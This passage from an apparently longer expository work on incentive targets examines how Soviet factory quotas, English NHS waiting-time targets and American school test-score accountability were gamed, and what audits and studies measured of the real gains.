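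In terms of Baker's model, changing the unit of a target changed the angle between the measure and what the country needed, meaning how closely the two were aligned. A bigger bonus would only have produced more of whatever scored well in that unit.

The best-known example, a factory that meets its plan for nails by weight with one giant nail, comes from a cartoon in the Soviet satirical magazine *Krokodil*, usually dated to 1954, and not from a recorded event. A worker asks who needs such a nail, and the manager replies that it doesn't matter because they have fulfilled the plan all at once. In 1957 *Newsweek* described a nail factory at Kuibyshev, on the Volga, which made only small nails when its quota was by number and only large ones when it was by weight. That story is at least physically possible, but it appeared after the cartoon, and *Newsweek*'s source is unclear. The steel sheet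 example is better evidence for the same problem.

### Storming, hidden capacity and the ratchet

The all-or-nothing bonus also affected when people worked. A slow first ten days did not affect the director's bonus if the factory made up the loss by the end of the month, and missing supplies often made a slow start unavoidable. In the last ten days, any tonne might decide whether the director received the bonus, so the factory ran machines that needed repair, put off maintenance and passed work of doubtful quality. Russians called this rush *shturmovshchina*, or storming. The next month then began with tired workers, worn machines and empty stores, which made another slow start likely.

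If storming failed, a manager could "prolong the day" by counting goods finished on the 2nd or 3rd as last month's output, which left the new month short from the start. Berliner's informants said this was frequent, but that inventing a figure outright was "a great crime and was rarely risked". Harrison nevertheless found many invented figures in the archives. Russians called these *pripiski*, meaning output "added on" to the true figure. Harrison explains that the reward might be a bonus, promotion or less attention from above, and that managers generally shared it with the people who helped them. They needed help because a customer waiting for steel would notice at once that it had not come. Superiors were often willing to cover for managers because their own standing depended on the same reports.

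After a secret decree against *pripiski* (the padding of output reports) in July 1946, courts convicted 242 of the 249 people prosecuted in the first few months and sentenced four of them to death. These convictions show that the state could punish false reporting severely, but not how common it was. Nove argued in 1956 that managers had no reason to cheat more in one year than in another, so false reports would inflate the level of reported output but not its growth rate. Gregory Grossman and Stephen Shenfield doubted this "law of equal cheating" because a more demanding plan gives managers more reason to lie.

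In December 1958 Nikita Khrushchev set out to match American meat consumption per head by 1965, which meant raising national deliveries from 8 million tons to more than 20 million. Aleksei Larionov, the party leader in the province of Riazan, made ambitious promises, and other regions copied him. Reported deliveries rose sharply at first. Farms slaughtered huge numbers of livestock, including horses, and this produced real meat but left less for later years. Officials also counted the same meat several times as it moved between provinces, and reported future deliveries as if they had already happened. The scandal broke in January 1961, and Larionov shot himself.

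Managers also had reason to mislead planners before the year began. A director knew better than the ministry what the factory could produce, and a low estimate brought an easier target. Planners who expected low estimates would add a margin to each. An honest director then risked an impossible target, so he had to understate capacity too. Weitzman (1976), in *The new Soviet incentive model*, describes planners and enterprises as adversaries in a game where the planners pay for expert assessors and both sides still argue over the result.

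Understating capacity helped a factory only until it produced all it could, because planners used each year's output as the starting point for the next year's target, a practice known as the ratchet. Suppose a factory can make 110 tonnes a year and has a plan for 100. Its director earns a bonus of 30% of salary for meeting the plan and another 1% for each tonne above it. Next year's plan will be this year's output plus 3 tonnes.

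| | Year 1 output | Year 1 bonus | Year 2 plan | Year 2 output | Year 2 bonus | Total bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works at capacity | 110 | 40% | 113 | 110 | 0 | 40% |
| Holds back in year 1 | 105 | 35% | 108 | 110 | 32% | 67% |

The director gives up 5% of salary in the first year and gains 32% in the second, while the country loses 5 tonnes of output. If there is a third year, even 110 tonnes in the second is too many, because it would lead to another impossible plan. The director who worked at capacity cannot earn the second year's bonus, so is tempted to miss the target badly and get a lower one next time. Weitzman also mentions this danger.

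Even a gentler ratchet, without the all-or-nothing bonus, removes much of the incentive to raise output. Suppose the bonus is a fixed sum for each tonne above target, and every year planners move the target a fraction λ of the way towards the latest output. One extra tonne this year raises next year's target by λ, the following year's by λ(1 − λ), and so on. These increases add up to one tonne, so the director eventually loses as much bonus as the extra tonne earned. The director gains only by valuing earlier bonuses more than later ones. With a discount rate of ρ a year, the gain is a share ρ/(ρ + λ) of the bonus. If ρ is 10% and λ is one half, that share is a sixth, though a director who expects to change jobs soon keeps more.

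### The reform of 1971

In 1971 the government began to introduce a bonus formula meant to make managers reveal what their enterprises could do. Planners first gave an enterprise a tentative target, y₀, and a tentative bonus fund, B₀. The enterprise could then choose its own target, y₁, which changed the planned fund to

B₀ + β(y₁ − y₀)

The enterprise received the planned fund plus α(y − y₁) if its actual output, y, exceeded its own target, y₁, or minus γ(y₁ − y) if it fell short. The coefficients had to satisfy 0 < α < β < γ. The newspaper *Ekonomicheskaya Gazeta* published standards that put α at least 30% below β and γ at least 30% above β.

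Take the factory that can make 110 tonnes, with a tentative target of 100, a tentative fund of 100 (thousand roubles, say), and coefficients of 7, 10 and 13. Its final bonus depends on the target it chooses:

| Own target | Planned bonus | Adjustment after producing 110 | Final bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | +70 | 170 |
| 105 | 150 | +35 | 185 |
| 110 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 115 | 250 | −65 | 185 |
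| 120 | 300 | −130 | 170 |

Accurate promises earn the most. A tonne promised in advance and delivered earns 10, while one delivered without being promised earns only 7, so understating output loses 3 per tonne. A tonne promised but not delivered earns 10 but then incurs a penalty of 13, so exaggerating also loses 3 per tonne.

If the enterprise is unsure of its output, it should raise its target until the expected gain from promising one more tonne equals the expected loss. Weitzman shows that its chance of meeting that target is then (γ − β)/(γ − α). With these coefficients the chance is one half, so the enterprise announces its median forecast. If planners raise γ to 17, it chooses a lower target that it has a 70% chance of meeting. A high γ suits steel or coal, where one missed delivery stops work in many other factories. Weitzman recommends basing the coefficients on the social value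 of promised output and of output above target, and on the social cost of a shortfall, though he found no evidence that Soviet planners had analysed how to set them.

The formula does not improve the indicator, so an enterprise could forecast its tonnage perfectly and still make the wrong products. Weitzman assumes that inputs and the product mix are fixed, so his model does not cover the thick steel or the boys' shoes.

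His formal model also omits the ratchet. Suppose planners set next year's tentative target equal to this year's output and leave the tentative fund at 100. If the factory promises and produces 110 tonnes in both years, it receives 200 and then 100. If it promises and produces 100 in the first year and 110 in the second, it receives 100 and then 200. The total is 300 either way, so the ten extra tonnes in the first year earn nothing overall, and the factory has a reason not to produce them if they require any effort.

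The reform was supposed to prevent this by fixing the numbers at the start of each five-year plan. Weitzman thought the longer delay considerably weakened the ratchet but did not remove it. While the numbers stay fixed, our factory gains 100 a year by being candid. But if planners base the new plan on the last year's output, the factory might hold back in the fifth year, giving up 100 then to gain 100 in each of the next five. The enterprise also had to believe that planners would wait until the next plan to change the numbers. The official instructions vaguely allowed them to reassign targets in extraordinary situations, and the authorities had sometimes adjusted bonus schemes in the past to even out the payments.

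Snowberger (1977), in a comment also called *The New Soviet Incentive Model*, began to analyse this problem with a two-period model in which planners adjust tentative targets to past results and the firm anticipates this. In *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole let the planner revise the whole scheme after seeing how the firm performs. Weitzman, writing while the Soviet reform was still spreading, tentatively thought that the scheme "looks like a clever innovation", but wanted to see how it worked before judging it. He had heard that some enterprises had trouble understanding the procedure, which would have weakened the scheme whether or not planners raised later targets. Grigoriadis concludes in lecture notes that counter-planning, in which firms chose their own targets, failed in practice because planners raised the next target. The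 theory predicts this, but he provides no measurements to support it.

### Shortage, prices and competition

A critic could accept all of this and still argue that the choice of indicator was a minor fault in the Soviet economy. Planners drew up balances to match the supply of each major good with its uses, but they had no prices that rose when a good ran short. Merchants and Mechanics' *An Economic History of Russia* (2017) gives Nove's example of a decision to expand Siberian oil. The new wells need machinery, large pipes, houses and perhaps a railway. The pipes and rails need steel, the steel needs iron ore and coking coal, and the mines may need new machines, which need more steel. Planners could not trace every consequence of even one such change. A better unit for measuring pipe would not have helped them work out how much to order, and honest forecasts would have shown them only what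 each factory could supply.

The critic is probably right about the scale of the damage, but shortage and bad indicators also made each other worse. Customers who want thin steel sheet will buy it elsewhere if they can, but a factory with no other supplier has to take thick sheet. The same dependence helps explain why customers signed for goods that never arrived. By the mid-1970s the profit rate was one of three main Soviet indicators, alongside the value of output and labour productivity. Switching to profit could not fix the problem alone, because profit calculated at fixed prices is a poor guide to what customers want. The interaction between shortage and indicators makes it hard to say how much of the harm came from the indicators themselves.

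Competition in the labour market seems to greatly reduce the ratchet effect, in which workers hold back because they expect employers to respond to high output by demanding more or paying less. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports an experiment that found substantial ratchet effects without competition and almost none with it, whether conditions favoured firms or workers. Soviet factories could work only for the state, so they could not respond to a higher quota by looking for another employer, as workers in a competitive market can.

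The problem also occurs in market economies. Stanley Mathewson in 1931 and Donald Roy in 1952 documented American workers deliberately restricting their output. The evidence on managers is harder to interpret. *The Ratchet Effect* (2022) warns that earlier tests can detect a ratchet where there is none. It instead uses annual surveys from 2011 to 2019 to test whether good results lead managers to see their next targets as harder. Governments have also continued to set output targets for organisations that face little competition. The policy scholars Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood later compared the targets for English hospitals with the Soviet ones.

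## Waiting-time targets in English hospitals

England's National Health Service (NHS) is funded from taxes and free to patients. For some forty years, many patients had waited a long time for planned operations when Tony Blair's Labour government set limits on those waits in 2000. From 2001, managers whose hospitals exceeded the limits risked losing their jobs. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) call this "targets and terror" and compare it with Soviet planning to see which of that system's faults had recurred.

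From the end of March 2001, no hospital was to have anyone waiting more than 18 months for planned admission. The limit fell to 15, 12 and 9 months in successive years, and to 6 months in December 2005 (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008, *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*). Emergency departments had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of patients within four hours of arrival from December 2004, and 95% from November 2010 (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019, *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*). A target dating from 1996 required ambulance services to reach 75% of category A calls, the immediately life-threatening ones, within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some services still managed only about 40%.

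Star ratings changed the penalty for missing targets. Every year from 2001 to 2005, the government or its inspectors gave each NHS trust, the body that runs a group of hospitals or an ambulance service, between zero and three stars. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, describe this as "naming and shaming". The stars condensed about 50 measures into one published score, which depended heavily on a few "key targets", mostly about waiting. Managers of failing trusts could lose their jobs, while successful trusts got more autonomy and could keep some of their surpluses.

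Soviet factories held back output because a good year led to a higher target. English hospitals had less reason to hold back, since they all faced the same maximum waiting times for planned treatment and the government had announced these years ahead. But Bevan and Hood point out that a common limit makes threshold effects worse, because a hospital already well within it gains nothing by shortening waits further and can even let them lengthen without missing the target.

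Reported performance improved substantially. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in emergency departments, but only 5.3% did between April and June 2004, even though more people were coming. After the eight-minute limit became a key target in 2002–03, the worst ambulance trust reached nearly 70% of its category A calls in time. By March 2003 almost nobody in England had waited over a year for a planned admission, compared with 10% of the waiting list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which had adopted star ratings.

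### Corrected times and queues outside the door

Much of this data came from the trusts being given star ratings. Ambulance response times should tail off unevenly, with no particular jump at eight minutes, but Bevan and Hood show a spike there. The spike strongly implies that calls answered in eight to nine minutes were recorded as within the eight-minute limit, although the ambulances had arrived no sooner. The Commission for Health Improvement, then the health inspectorate, found evidence in a third of ambulance trusts that someone had "corrected" times to bring them under the limit.

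Ambulance services also had some freedom in how they classified and timed calls. The share of emergency calls that they logged as category A ranged from under 10% to over 50%, and it was unclear when the clock started. In some cases, patients in urgent need waited behind less serious cases labelled category A. There were strong allegations that some trusts moved depots from the countryside into towns. Such moves would have changed the service itself, not just the records, and may have got help to more people in time, but they would have left rural patients worse off.

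Emergency waits also peaked at four hours, though less sharply. Hospitals had several ways to produce that peak besides treating people faster. Doctors told the British Medical Association that their hospitals had drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring performance. Some hospitals made patients wait in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, which kept those ambulances from answering other calls. A separate target gave hospitals 12 hours to find an emergency patient a bed, and some met it by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

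The inspectors' surveys of patients provided a rough check on official figures for the four-hour limit. In 2004–05, the official figure for waits within four hours was 96%, while the survey figure was 77%. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but the gap is too large to ignore. The survey figure had been 69% two years earlier, so if the two surveys are comparable, patients noticed a real improvement, but a smaller one than the government reported.

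For planned treatment, the waiting list was the easiest thing to alter. In 2001 the National Audit Office, which audits central government, reported that nine trusts had "inappropriately" adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Some adjustments were made by junior staff following a wrong procedure, and some appeared deliberate. In five of the nine cases, the adjustments were discovered only after pressure from outsiders. The following year another watchdog, the Audit Commission, spot-checked 41 trusts and found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three.

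In the worst case Bevan and Hood describe, a major hospital cancelled and delayed follow-up eye appointments because it had a target only for new patients. It reported no false figures, but 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, according to the hospital's own incident forms, and the true number is probably higher. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this kind of neglect when two tasks compete for the same clinic hours and only one has a target.

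Across these inquiries, the share of organisations caught gaming ran from 7% to 33%. Nobody audited the figures systematically, so the evidence emerged by accident, and Bevan and Hood admit they cannot say how much of the improvement was genuine. They suspect that ministers preferred not to know. A minister who has promised shorter waits has the same reason to ignore gaming as the Soviet officials who covered for padded reports. The star ratings also gave patients little information about the quality of treatment. One study of adult critical care found no relationship between a hospital's rating and its clinical results.

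### Stafford Hospital

Critics of targets most often cite Stafford Hospital, run by the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust. The Healthcare Commission, by then the inspectorate, investigated the hospital because of concern about its death rates and standards of care. The commission's highly critical report of March 2009 led to the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Inquiry under the barrister Robert Francis. His main finding, The Independent reported, was that staff had "routinely neglected" patients after managers became preoccupied with cutting costs and meeting targets, and that the trust had lost sight of its duty to provide safe care.

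This puts targets among the causes, alongside money, and blames the people who let both crowd out care. It is hard to blame the targets alone, because every trust in England had a four-hour limit to meet and most did not end up like Stafford. But Stafford does show that managers can give most of their attention to a few numbers while the wards deteriorate in ways those numbers don't measure.

According to the same newspaper report, between 400 and 1,200 more people died from 2005 to 2008 than a statistical forecast had predicted. Such a difference can be a sign of poor care, but it doesn't show which deaths better care would have prevented, let alone how many were due to targets. Campaigners often quote the range as the number of people killed by neglect.

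### England against Scotland

Propper and colleagues used Scotland as a comparison to estimate what would have happened to English waiting times without the targets. The two countries had a common health policy until devolution in 1999. Afterwards England set falling limits on waits, published results and threatened managers with sanctions, while Scotland kept a 12-month guarantee, did not publish waits by hospital, and had no comparable sanctions until at least 2004. Propper and colleagues measured the change in English waits between the late 1990s and the years 2000 to 2004, then subtracted the change in Scotland over the same period to remove the effects of anything that influenced both countries equally.

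By this estimate, the targets cut the average wait for planned treatment by 13 days. The effect was concentrated among people who would have waited longest. The 90th-percentile wait, which nine in ten patients do not exceed, fell by 55 days, while the shortest waits grew by about a day.

Most of the estimated 13-day benefit comes from England avoiding a rise in waits that Scotland experienced. After allowing for the trend common to both countries, the average wait rose by 12 days in Scotland and fell by less than one day in England. The estimate therefore assumes that England would otherwise have followed Scotland, which is plausible because waits in Wales and Northern Ireland went the same way as Scotland's. A companion paper, *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008), found that the size of the effect varied with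 the data source, but that long waits in England fell relative to Scotland in all of them.

Propper and colleagues then looked for signs that hospitals had shifted effort away from other work, as the multitask model predicts, by sending planned patients home early or admitting fewer emergencies. Relative to Scotland, planned admissions rose by 11%, with no detectable change in emergency admissions or length of stay. Waits did not cluster just under the limit, perhaps because it would drop by another three months the next spring. Deaths within 30 days of admission, both from all causes and after heart attacks, fell relative to Scotland. Heart-attack patients do not join a waiting list, so it would be rash to credit the target with saving them, but there is no sign here that it harmed them.

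Propper and colleagues found that hospitals altered their waiting lists. Hospitals could "suspend" patients who were unfit for surgery or could not make the date, which stopped the count of their waiting time. They could also remove patients who had died or found treatment elsewhere. Both practices are legitimate, but they also bring a hospital closer to its target, so the researchers examined whether they increased with pressure. They measured the pressure on each English hospital by the share of its waiting patients who would breach the limit within the next three months unless it treated them. For each percentage-point increase in that share, admissions rose by just under 1%, suspensions by about 2% and removals by nearly 3%. A hospital under heavy pressure admitted about 400 more patients a quarter than one under little pressure, suspended about 70 more and removed about 180 more.

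Propper and colleagues doubt that this did much harm, because death rates were no worse in the hospitals under most pressure. That is reassuring about the patients hospitals treated. But as they acknowledge, those death rates exclude anyone a hospital removed from its list and never admitted. Their data also do not identify who was removed, so they don't show whether hospitals nearing a deadline tidied their lists properly or dropped people who still needed an operation.

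### Bunching at four hours

The four-hour limit was harder to evaluate because it applied throughout England and nobody had kept systematic records of emergency waits before it came in. Gruber and colleagues used the bunching itself as evidence. Their records of 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013 show a very large spike in departures just before four hours. By then, hospitals also paid a fine in any week they missed the 95% target. The fine was equivalent to $300 for each patient who overstayed, about twice what a hospital earned from an average emergency patient.

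The researchers first estimated how long patients would have stayed without the four-hour limit. They fitted a smooth curve to the number of patients leaving in each ten-minute interval, excluding those who left between three hours and six hours 40 minutes, and used the curve to fill that gap. Actual departures were well above the curve just before four hours and below it afterwards. The surplus matched the shortfall, so the extra patients leaving before four hours were those whom staff dealt with sooner because of the limit. Their stays were 59 minutes shorter on average. Across all patients in the excluded range, the average reduction was 21 minutes.

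Working out the effect on deaths takes another step, because the patients who leave just before four hours now include some who would have left then anyway and others who would have stayed longer without the deadline. Patients who stay longer tend to be sicker. Suppose that three in four would have left then anyway and have a 2.6% chance of dying within 30 days, while the other one in four have a 3.8% chance. If the deadline made no difference to anyone's health, 2.9% of the whole group would die within 30 days (0.75 × 2.6 + 0.25 × 3.8). If only 2.5% do, the deadline has saved four lives per thousand of these patients.

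The inputs to that example are invented, but the answer is close to what Gruber and colleagues found. Deaths within 30 days were 0.4 percentage points lower than the mixture alone would predict, a fall of 14%. After a year, the fall was about 3%. The published version, *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023), also gives 21 minutes and 14%.

The target also changed treatment. The chance of admission to a ward rose by 4.6 percentage points, or 12%, and doctors ordered slightly more tests. Gruber and colleagues found no significant increase in procedures or in days spent in hospital, which suggests that many of the extra admissions were made to end the measured wait. The government still paid for these admissions, and total spending per patient over 30 days rose by about 5%. If each person saved lived only one more year and needed no further spending, the cost was $43,000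 per year of life, around the top of the range that British health authorities usually accept.

A 14% fall in deaths is large for a 21-minute reduction in waiting, and the estimate depends on a curve that nobody can check against a year without the target. The method assumes that staff did not hurry the sickest or the healthiest patients through ahead of others. The patients they moved forward were of similar age to those who overstayed and had slightly worse medical histories, which if anything would hide some of the benefit. The method also assumes that the target did not affect patients who left within three hours. When many people were close to the deadline, new arrivals did wait longer, but only those whom Gruber and colleagues expected to stay beyond three hours anyway.

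The final digits of the recorded waits suggest that staff had miscoded fewer than 1% of them, so hospitals were probably not just rewriting the times, as the ambulance trusts had. Nearly a quarter of hospitals also missed the target by less than two percentage points in 2011–12, and they would probably have reported meeting it if they had been able to falsify their results.

If the fall in deaths is real, either shorter waits or extra admissions could explain it. Among 36 groups of diagnoses, those with the largest cuts in waiting had the largest falls in deaths, but those with larger increases in admissions did not have larger falls. The fall in deaths was also about the same on days when full wards left hospitals less room for extra admissions. In a column for VoxEU, an economics website, the researchers call this strong evidence that shorter waits explain the fall, though not proof of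 cause. Later data also support this explanation. HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission face increased mortality risk* reports a BMJ study of more than 5 million patients in England between 2016 and 2018, which found one extra death for every 82 patients admitted six to eight hours after arriving.

Bevan and Hood's findings cover the years up to 2005, so these results do not overturn them. Gruber and colleagues estimate the deadline's effect a decade later, taking the staff and computer systems of that time as given. They do not estimate what the whole policy achieved after 2000.

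### Why a gamed deadline can save lives

A placeholder admission is gaming, but a gamed target can still be worthwhile, as the courier's bonus was at a low enough rate. It is worthwhile if the useful work it produces outweighs the waste and harm that come with it, which can happen even when much of the reported improvement is false.

The four-hour limit had another, possibly unintended, advantage. Emergency patients just short of the cut-off include many of the sickest, because those with the most dangerous diagnoses are the most likely to still be in the department after four hours. The limit therefore pushed staff towards patients for whom an hour mattered. Staff had much less reason to hurry once a patient had waited more than four hours, since the fine was the same at five hours as at ten.

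In other cases, services met targets without doing useful work, or helped some patients while harming others. Changing a recorded response time from eight and a half minutes to just under eight is far easier than getting an ambulance across town, and it helps no one. Seeing new eye patients promptly did help them, but the hospital took that time from patients who were going blind.

In 2025 the government began publishing league tables of NHS trusts, reviving public ranking two decades after the last star ratings. The remedies that Bevan and Hood proposed in 2006 would suit league tables too. They wanted an independent body to audit performance data, and some uncertainty about what inspectors would measure and when, much like the coin toss between formulas in Ederer, Holden and Meyer's model. They also wanted inspectors to visit in person. In American and Australian nursing homes, they note,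 a member of staff almost always gives inspectors a useful tip-off during a visit.

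## Test scores as the measure of schools and teachers

Bevan and Hood wanted an independent body to check the figures that English hospitals reported about themselves. American schools have had a similar check for decades. The federal government regularly gives a sample of pupils the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a test with no consequences for them or their teachers. States also run their own tests, and many have used the results to reward or punish schools. Comparing results from the two kinds of test gives some idea of how much pupils have really learned, and researchers have also followed Texas pupils into adult life.

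### How a pass rate became a sanction

The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, which President George W. Bush signed in January 2002, required states to test pupils in reading and mathematics every year from grade three to grade eight, when most are between 8 and 14 years old, and once more in high school. Each state chose its own tests and set the score that counted as "proficient". States had to judge each school by the share of its pupils who reached that score. The share had to rise on a schedule to 100% by 2014, both for the whole school and for particular groups, such as poor pupils and ethnic minorities.

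If a school fell behind for several years in a row, its district had to pay for extra help, such as private tutoring, and let pupils move to another public school. If the school kept failing, the authorities could close it or replace its staff. Much of the best evidence on how schools respond to such threats comes from Chicago, which introduced a similar policy in the 1996–97 school year. *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (Jacob, 2002) studied the Chicago policy using year-to-year records of individual pupils.

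Chicago judged its schools by the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a commercially published multiple-choice exam. A school went on probation if fewer than 15% of its pupils reached the national norm in reading. In the first year, 71 elementary schools with more than 45,000 pupils went on probation, and their staff could lose their jobs if scores did not improve. Pupils in grades three, six and eight had to reach a minimum score in reading and maths or go to summer school, and most of those who failed again in August had to repeat the year. Roughly a fifth of third-graders repeated the year.

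Scores rose quickly. Between 1993 and 1996, Chicago's results had moved closely in line with those of other cities in Illinois and the Midwest, none of which adopted a comparable policy. Then Chicago pulled away. Jacob estimates that the policy raised maths scores by about 0.35 standard deviations and reading scores by about 0.25. (The standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread, and a gain of 0.35 would lift a pupil from the exact middle of the range to about the 64th percentile.)

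### What the exam sampled

An exam can cover only a fraction of what a class learns in a year. Suppose a maths course contains 200 skills and the exam has 40 questions. If teachers, like Bentham's examination candidates, can't predict what will come up, they have to cover the whole course, and the score is a fair guide to all 200 skills. But if 30 of the questions test the same skills every year, a teacher can concentrate on those skills, and the score becomes a poor guide to the rest. Holmstrom and Milgrom's teacher had one task that a test could measure and another that it could not. In practice, the same problem arises within a single subject, because the test covers only part of it.

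Jacob looked for this by comparing answers to identical questions, since Chicago used the same version of the exam in 1994, 1996 and 1998. After the policy began, the share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points on basic skills such as arithmetic and place value, but by only 1.7 points on estimation, interpreting data and word problems. Pupils improved by 5.7 points on calculations with fractions and hardly at all on multi-step word problems. Arithmetic made up a large part of the Iowa test and is relatively easy to teach.

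In reading, the gains depended on where a question came in the exam, not on its type. After allowing for difficulty, performance improved by 3.6 points on the first fifth of the questions and by 6.7 points on the last fifth. Jacob attributes this to stamina, with fewer pupils giving up before the end because more was at stake. Pupils also left fewer questions blank, but he calculates that guessing could account for at most 10 to 15% of the overall gains. He cites research by David Figlio and Joshua Winicki suggesting that schools changed the meals they served during testing, which may also have helped with stamina.

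Only some of these gains reflect new learning. A pupil who can now add fractions has learned something useful, even if the teacher took the time from word problems (effort diversion). Working harder on exam day does not improve pupils' skills, although it may make the score a more accurate record of what they could already do.

### Pupils near the pass mark

A pass rate also affects which pupils get a teacher's attention. Suppose the pass mark is 60, and a teacher with a class of 30 has time to add a total of 30 points to her pupils' scores. She can bring six pupils up from 55 to 60, which raises the pass rate by 20 percentage points, or bring one pupil up from 25 to 55, which doesn't change the pass rate. The class average goes up by one point either way.

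Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach tested for this threshold effect in *Left Behind by Design* (2010). They compared Chicago pupils who sat the exam under No Child Left Behind with pupils who had similar earlier scores but sat it before the law applied. Scores rose noticeably for pupils in the middle of the range but not for the weakest. They found the same pattern after Chicago's own 1996 reform. The required standard differed between programmes and grades, and the results suggest that teachers shifted attention towards pupils near whichever standard applied.

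Jacob's figures support this, but they also suggest that schools did not target their help very precisely. Pupils who had previously scored between the 10th and 50th percentiles nationally gained more than classmates above or below them. The differences between schools were much larger. In sixth-grade maths, pupils in the weakest schools gained 0.159 standard deviations more than comparable pupils in the strongest schools, which were in little danger of probation. Jacob concludes that most of the response was school-wide. A head teacher who adopts a new maths course or lengthens the reading lesson usually does it for everyone, including pupils with no chance of passing.

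### Children and subjects that did not count

A school can raise its results without improving its teaching if it can exclude low scores. In Chicago, many pupils in special education did not take the Iowa test, and many of those who did had scores that did not count towards probation. After allowing for pupils' backgrounds, their earlier scores and existing trends, Jacob found that by 1998 the policy had raised the share of pupils in special education by one to three percentage points, a relative increase of 14 to 24%.

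Special-education placements increased most in the schools that had most to gain. Among sixth-graders with low earlier scores, they rose by half in the lowest-performing schools and by about 32% in the middle group, and did not rise in the best. The increase followed the threat of probation so closely that a general change in how teachers identified learning difficulties probably does not explain it. However, in *High Stakes in Chicago*, a shorter account of the study in Education Next, Jacob says that these placements explain only a small fraction of the test-score gains.

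Schools also held more pupils back before they reached the grades where the exam decided promotion. In 1997 the share of second-graders repeating the year was double its 1993–95 level, and the share in grades four, five and seven rose by 150 to 200%, from a little over 1%. Jacob interprets this as a way of giving weak pupils another year to prepare. Some of the children may have needed special education or an extra year, so it is not certain that either practice was gaming in the sense of adding nothing to the goal. Jacob points out that there was little good evidence on the long-term effects of either.

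Science and social studies did not count under Chicago's policy. Scores in both still rose after it began, but gains in maths and reading were two to four times larger. The weakest pupils made the smallest gains in science and social studies, which suggests that schools took time from those subjects mainly to help these pupils catch up in reading and maths. Kentucky tested different subjects in different grades, and a survey that Jacob cites found that teachers spent more time on maths and science in the grades where those subjects were tested.

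No Child Left Behind caused a similar shift across the country. In *Under Pressure*, Reback, Rockoff and Schwartz compared very similar schools in different states, where state rules put some at greater risk of failing than others. Teachers at the schools at greater risk felt less secure in their jobs, and those schools gave more time to specialist teachers of the tested subjects and less to whole-class lessons. Yet their pupils did no worse in reading, maths or science, and enjoyed learning at least as much. Schools can therefore divert some effort without pupils doing worse overall.

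### Catching teachers who changed the answers

Some teachers falsified the results. Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve* describes teachers changing pupils' responses on the answer sheets and giving pupils the correct answers. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and the economist Steven Levitt estimated how many did so, using Iowa test results from Chicago. Nobody had confessed, so they inferred cheating from the answers, using a method that combines two signals.

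One sign that a teacher has altered answer sheets is an unexpected rise in a class's scores followed by a fall the next year. Altering the answers does not add to what the pupils know, so their scores drop when someone else is in charge of the next exam. Pupils whose scores rose because of good teaching keep most of what they learned, and their scores the following year reflect it.

The other signal is a suspicious pattern in the answers. A teacher correcting thirty sheets in a hurry is likely to fill in the same run of answers on many of them, so half the class's sheets might match on several consecutive questions, perhaps including the same mistake. Altered sheets can also show weak pupils getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

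Each signal has innocent explanations. A class may have had an unusually good year and then an unusually bad one, and pupils who have all learned the same topic from the same teacher may well answer alike. It is much harder to explain both signals in the same classroom. Suppose that a city has 1,000 classrooms, and that an investigator lists the 50 with the strangest changes in scores and the 50 with the strangest answers. If there were no cheating and the two signals were unrelated, one would expect only two or three classrooms to be on both lists. If 20 are on both, about 17 of them need another explanation. (These numbers are invented, but the reasoning is the same.)

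Jacob and Levitt estimate that serious cheating took place in at least 4 to 5% of Chicago's elementary classrooms each year. This estimate is a minimum because a teacher who changes a few scattered answers leaves little trace. Cheating seemed to respond strongly to quite small changes in incentives, and it became more common after Chicago introduced its policy. However, Jacob reports that the increase in cheating could explain only an extremely small part of the city's gains.

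The school district later retested some classrooms under close supervision. Scores fell sharply in the classrooms that the method had flagged, while those with large gains but ordinary answers kept most of their gains. This direct check on the method was better than any further analysis of the original answer sheets could have been. According to *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?*, a summary of both studies by the National Bureau of Economic Research, teachers in some Californian schools could then earn up to $25,000 for large improvements in scores, so the temptation to cheat existed outside Chicago too.

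### Checking one test against another

The supervised retest repeated the rewarded exam under stricter conditions, so it could detect falsified answers but not narrow teaching. A pupil who has practised only the skills on the Iowa test will do well on it even under supervision. An audit measure, in this case a different maths test that nobody has a reason to prepare for, is needed to find out whether the pupil has learned more maths.

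NAEP is well suited to checking state test results because it gives each pupil only some of the questions and reports no scores for individual children or schools, so teachers gain nothing by preparing a class for it. In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (2000), Klein, Hamilton and colleagues used NAEP to check results on the state's own exam, the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS). Texas rewarded and sanctioned schools based on their TAAS scores, which had risen very fast.

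On NAEP, Texas fourth-graders had improved significantly more in maths than fourth-graders nationally, but Klein and colleagues found no such advantage in eighth-grade maths. The fourth-grade gain was also smaller than the gain on TAAS. The results differed even more on the gap between white pupils and black and Hispanic pupils, which was shrinking fast on TAAS but was much larger and growing slightly on NAEP. Klein and colleagues also noted that many schools spent a lot of class time on TAAS-specific preparation, and that schools with many poor and minority pupils may have done so more than others. If so, TAAS would have exaggerated progress most for poor and minority pupils, whom it was meant to protect.

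The paper appeared two weeks before the presidential election in which Bush, then governor of Texas, ran. It seemed to contradict another RAND study, published that summer, which had praised Texas for its NAEP gains. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* examined the conflict. The two studies disagreed about how Texas compared with other states, but both could be right that its pupils had made some progress. Neither showed NAEP gains nearly as large as those on TAAS. The evidence that TAAS scores were inflated is therefore stronger than the evidence that Texan schools had failed to improve.

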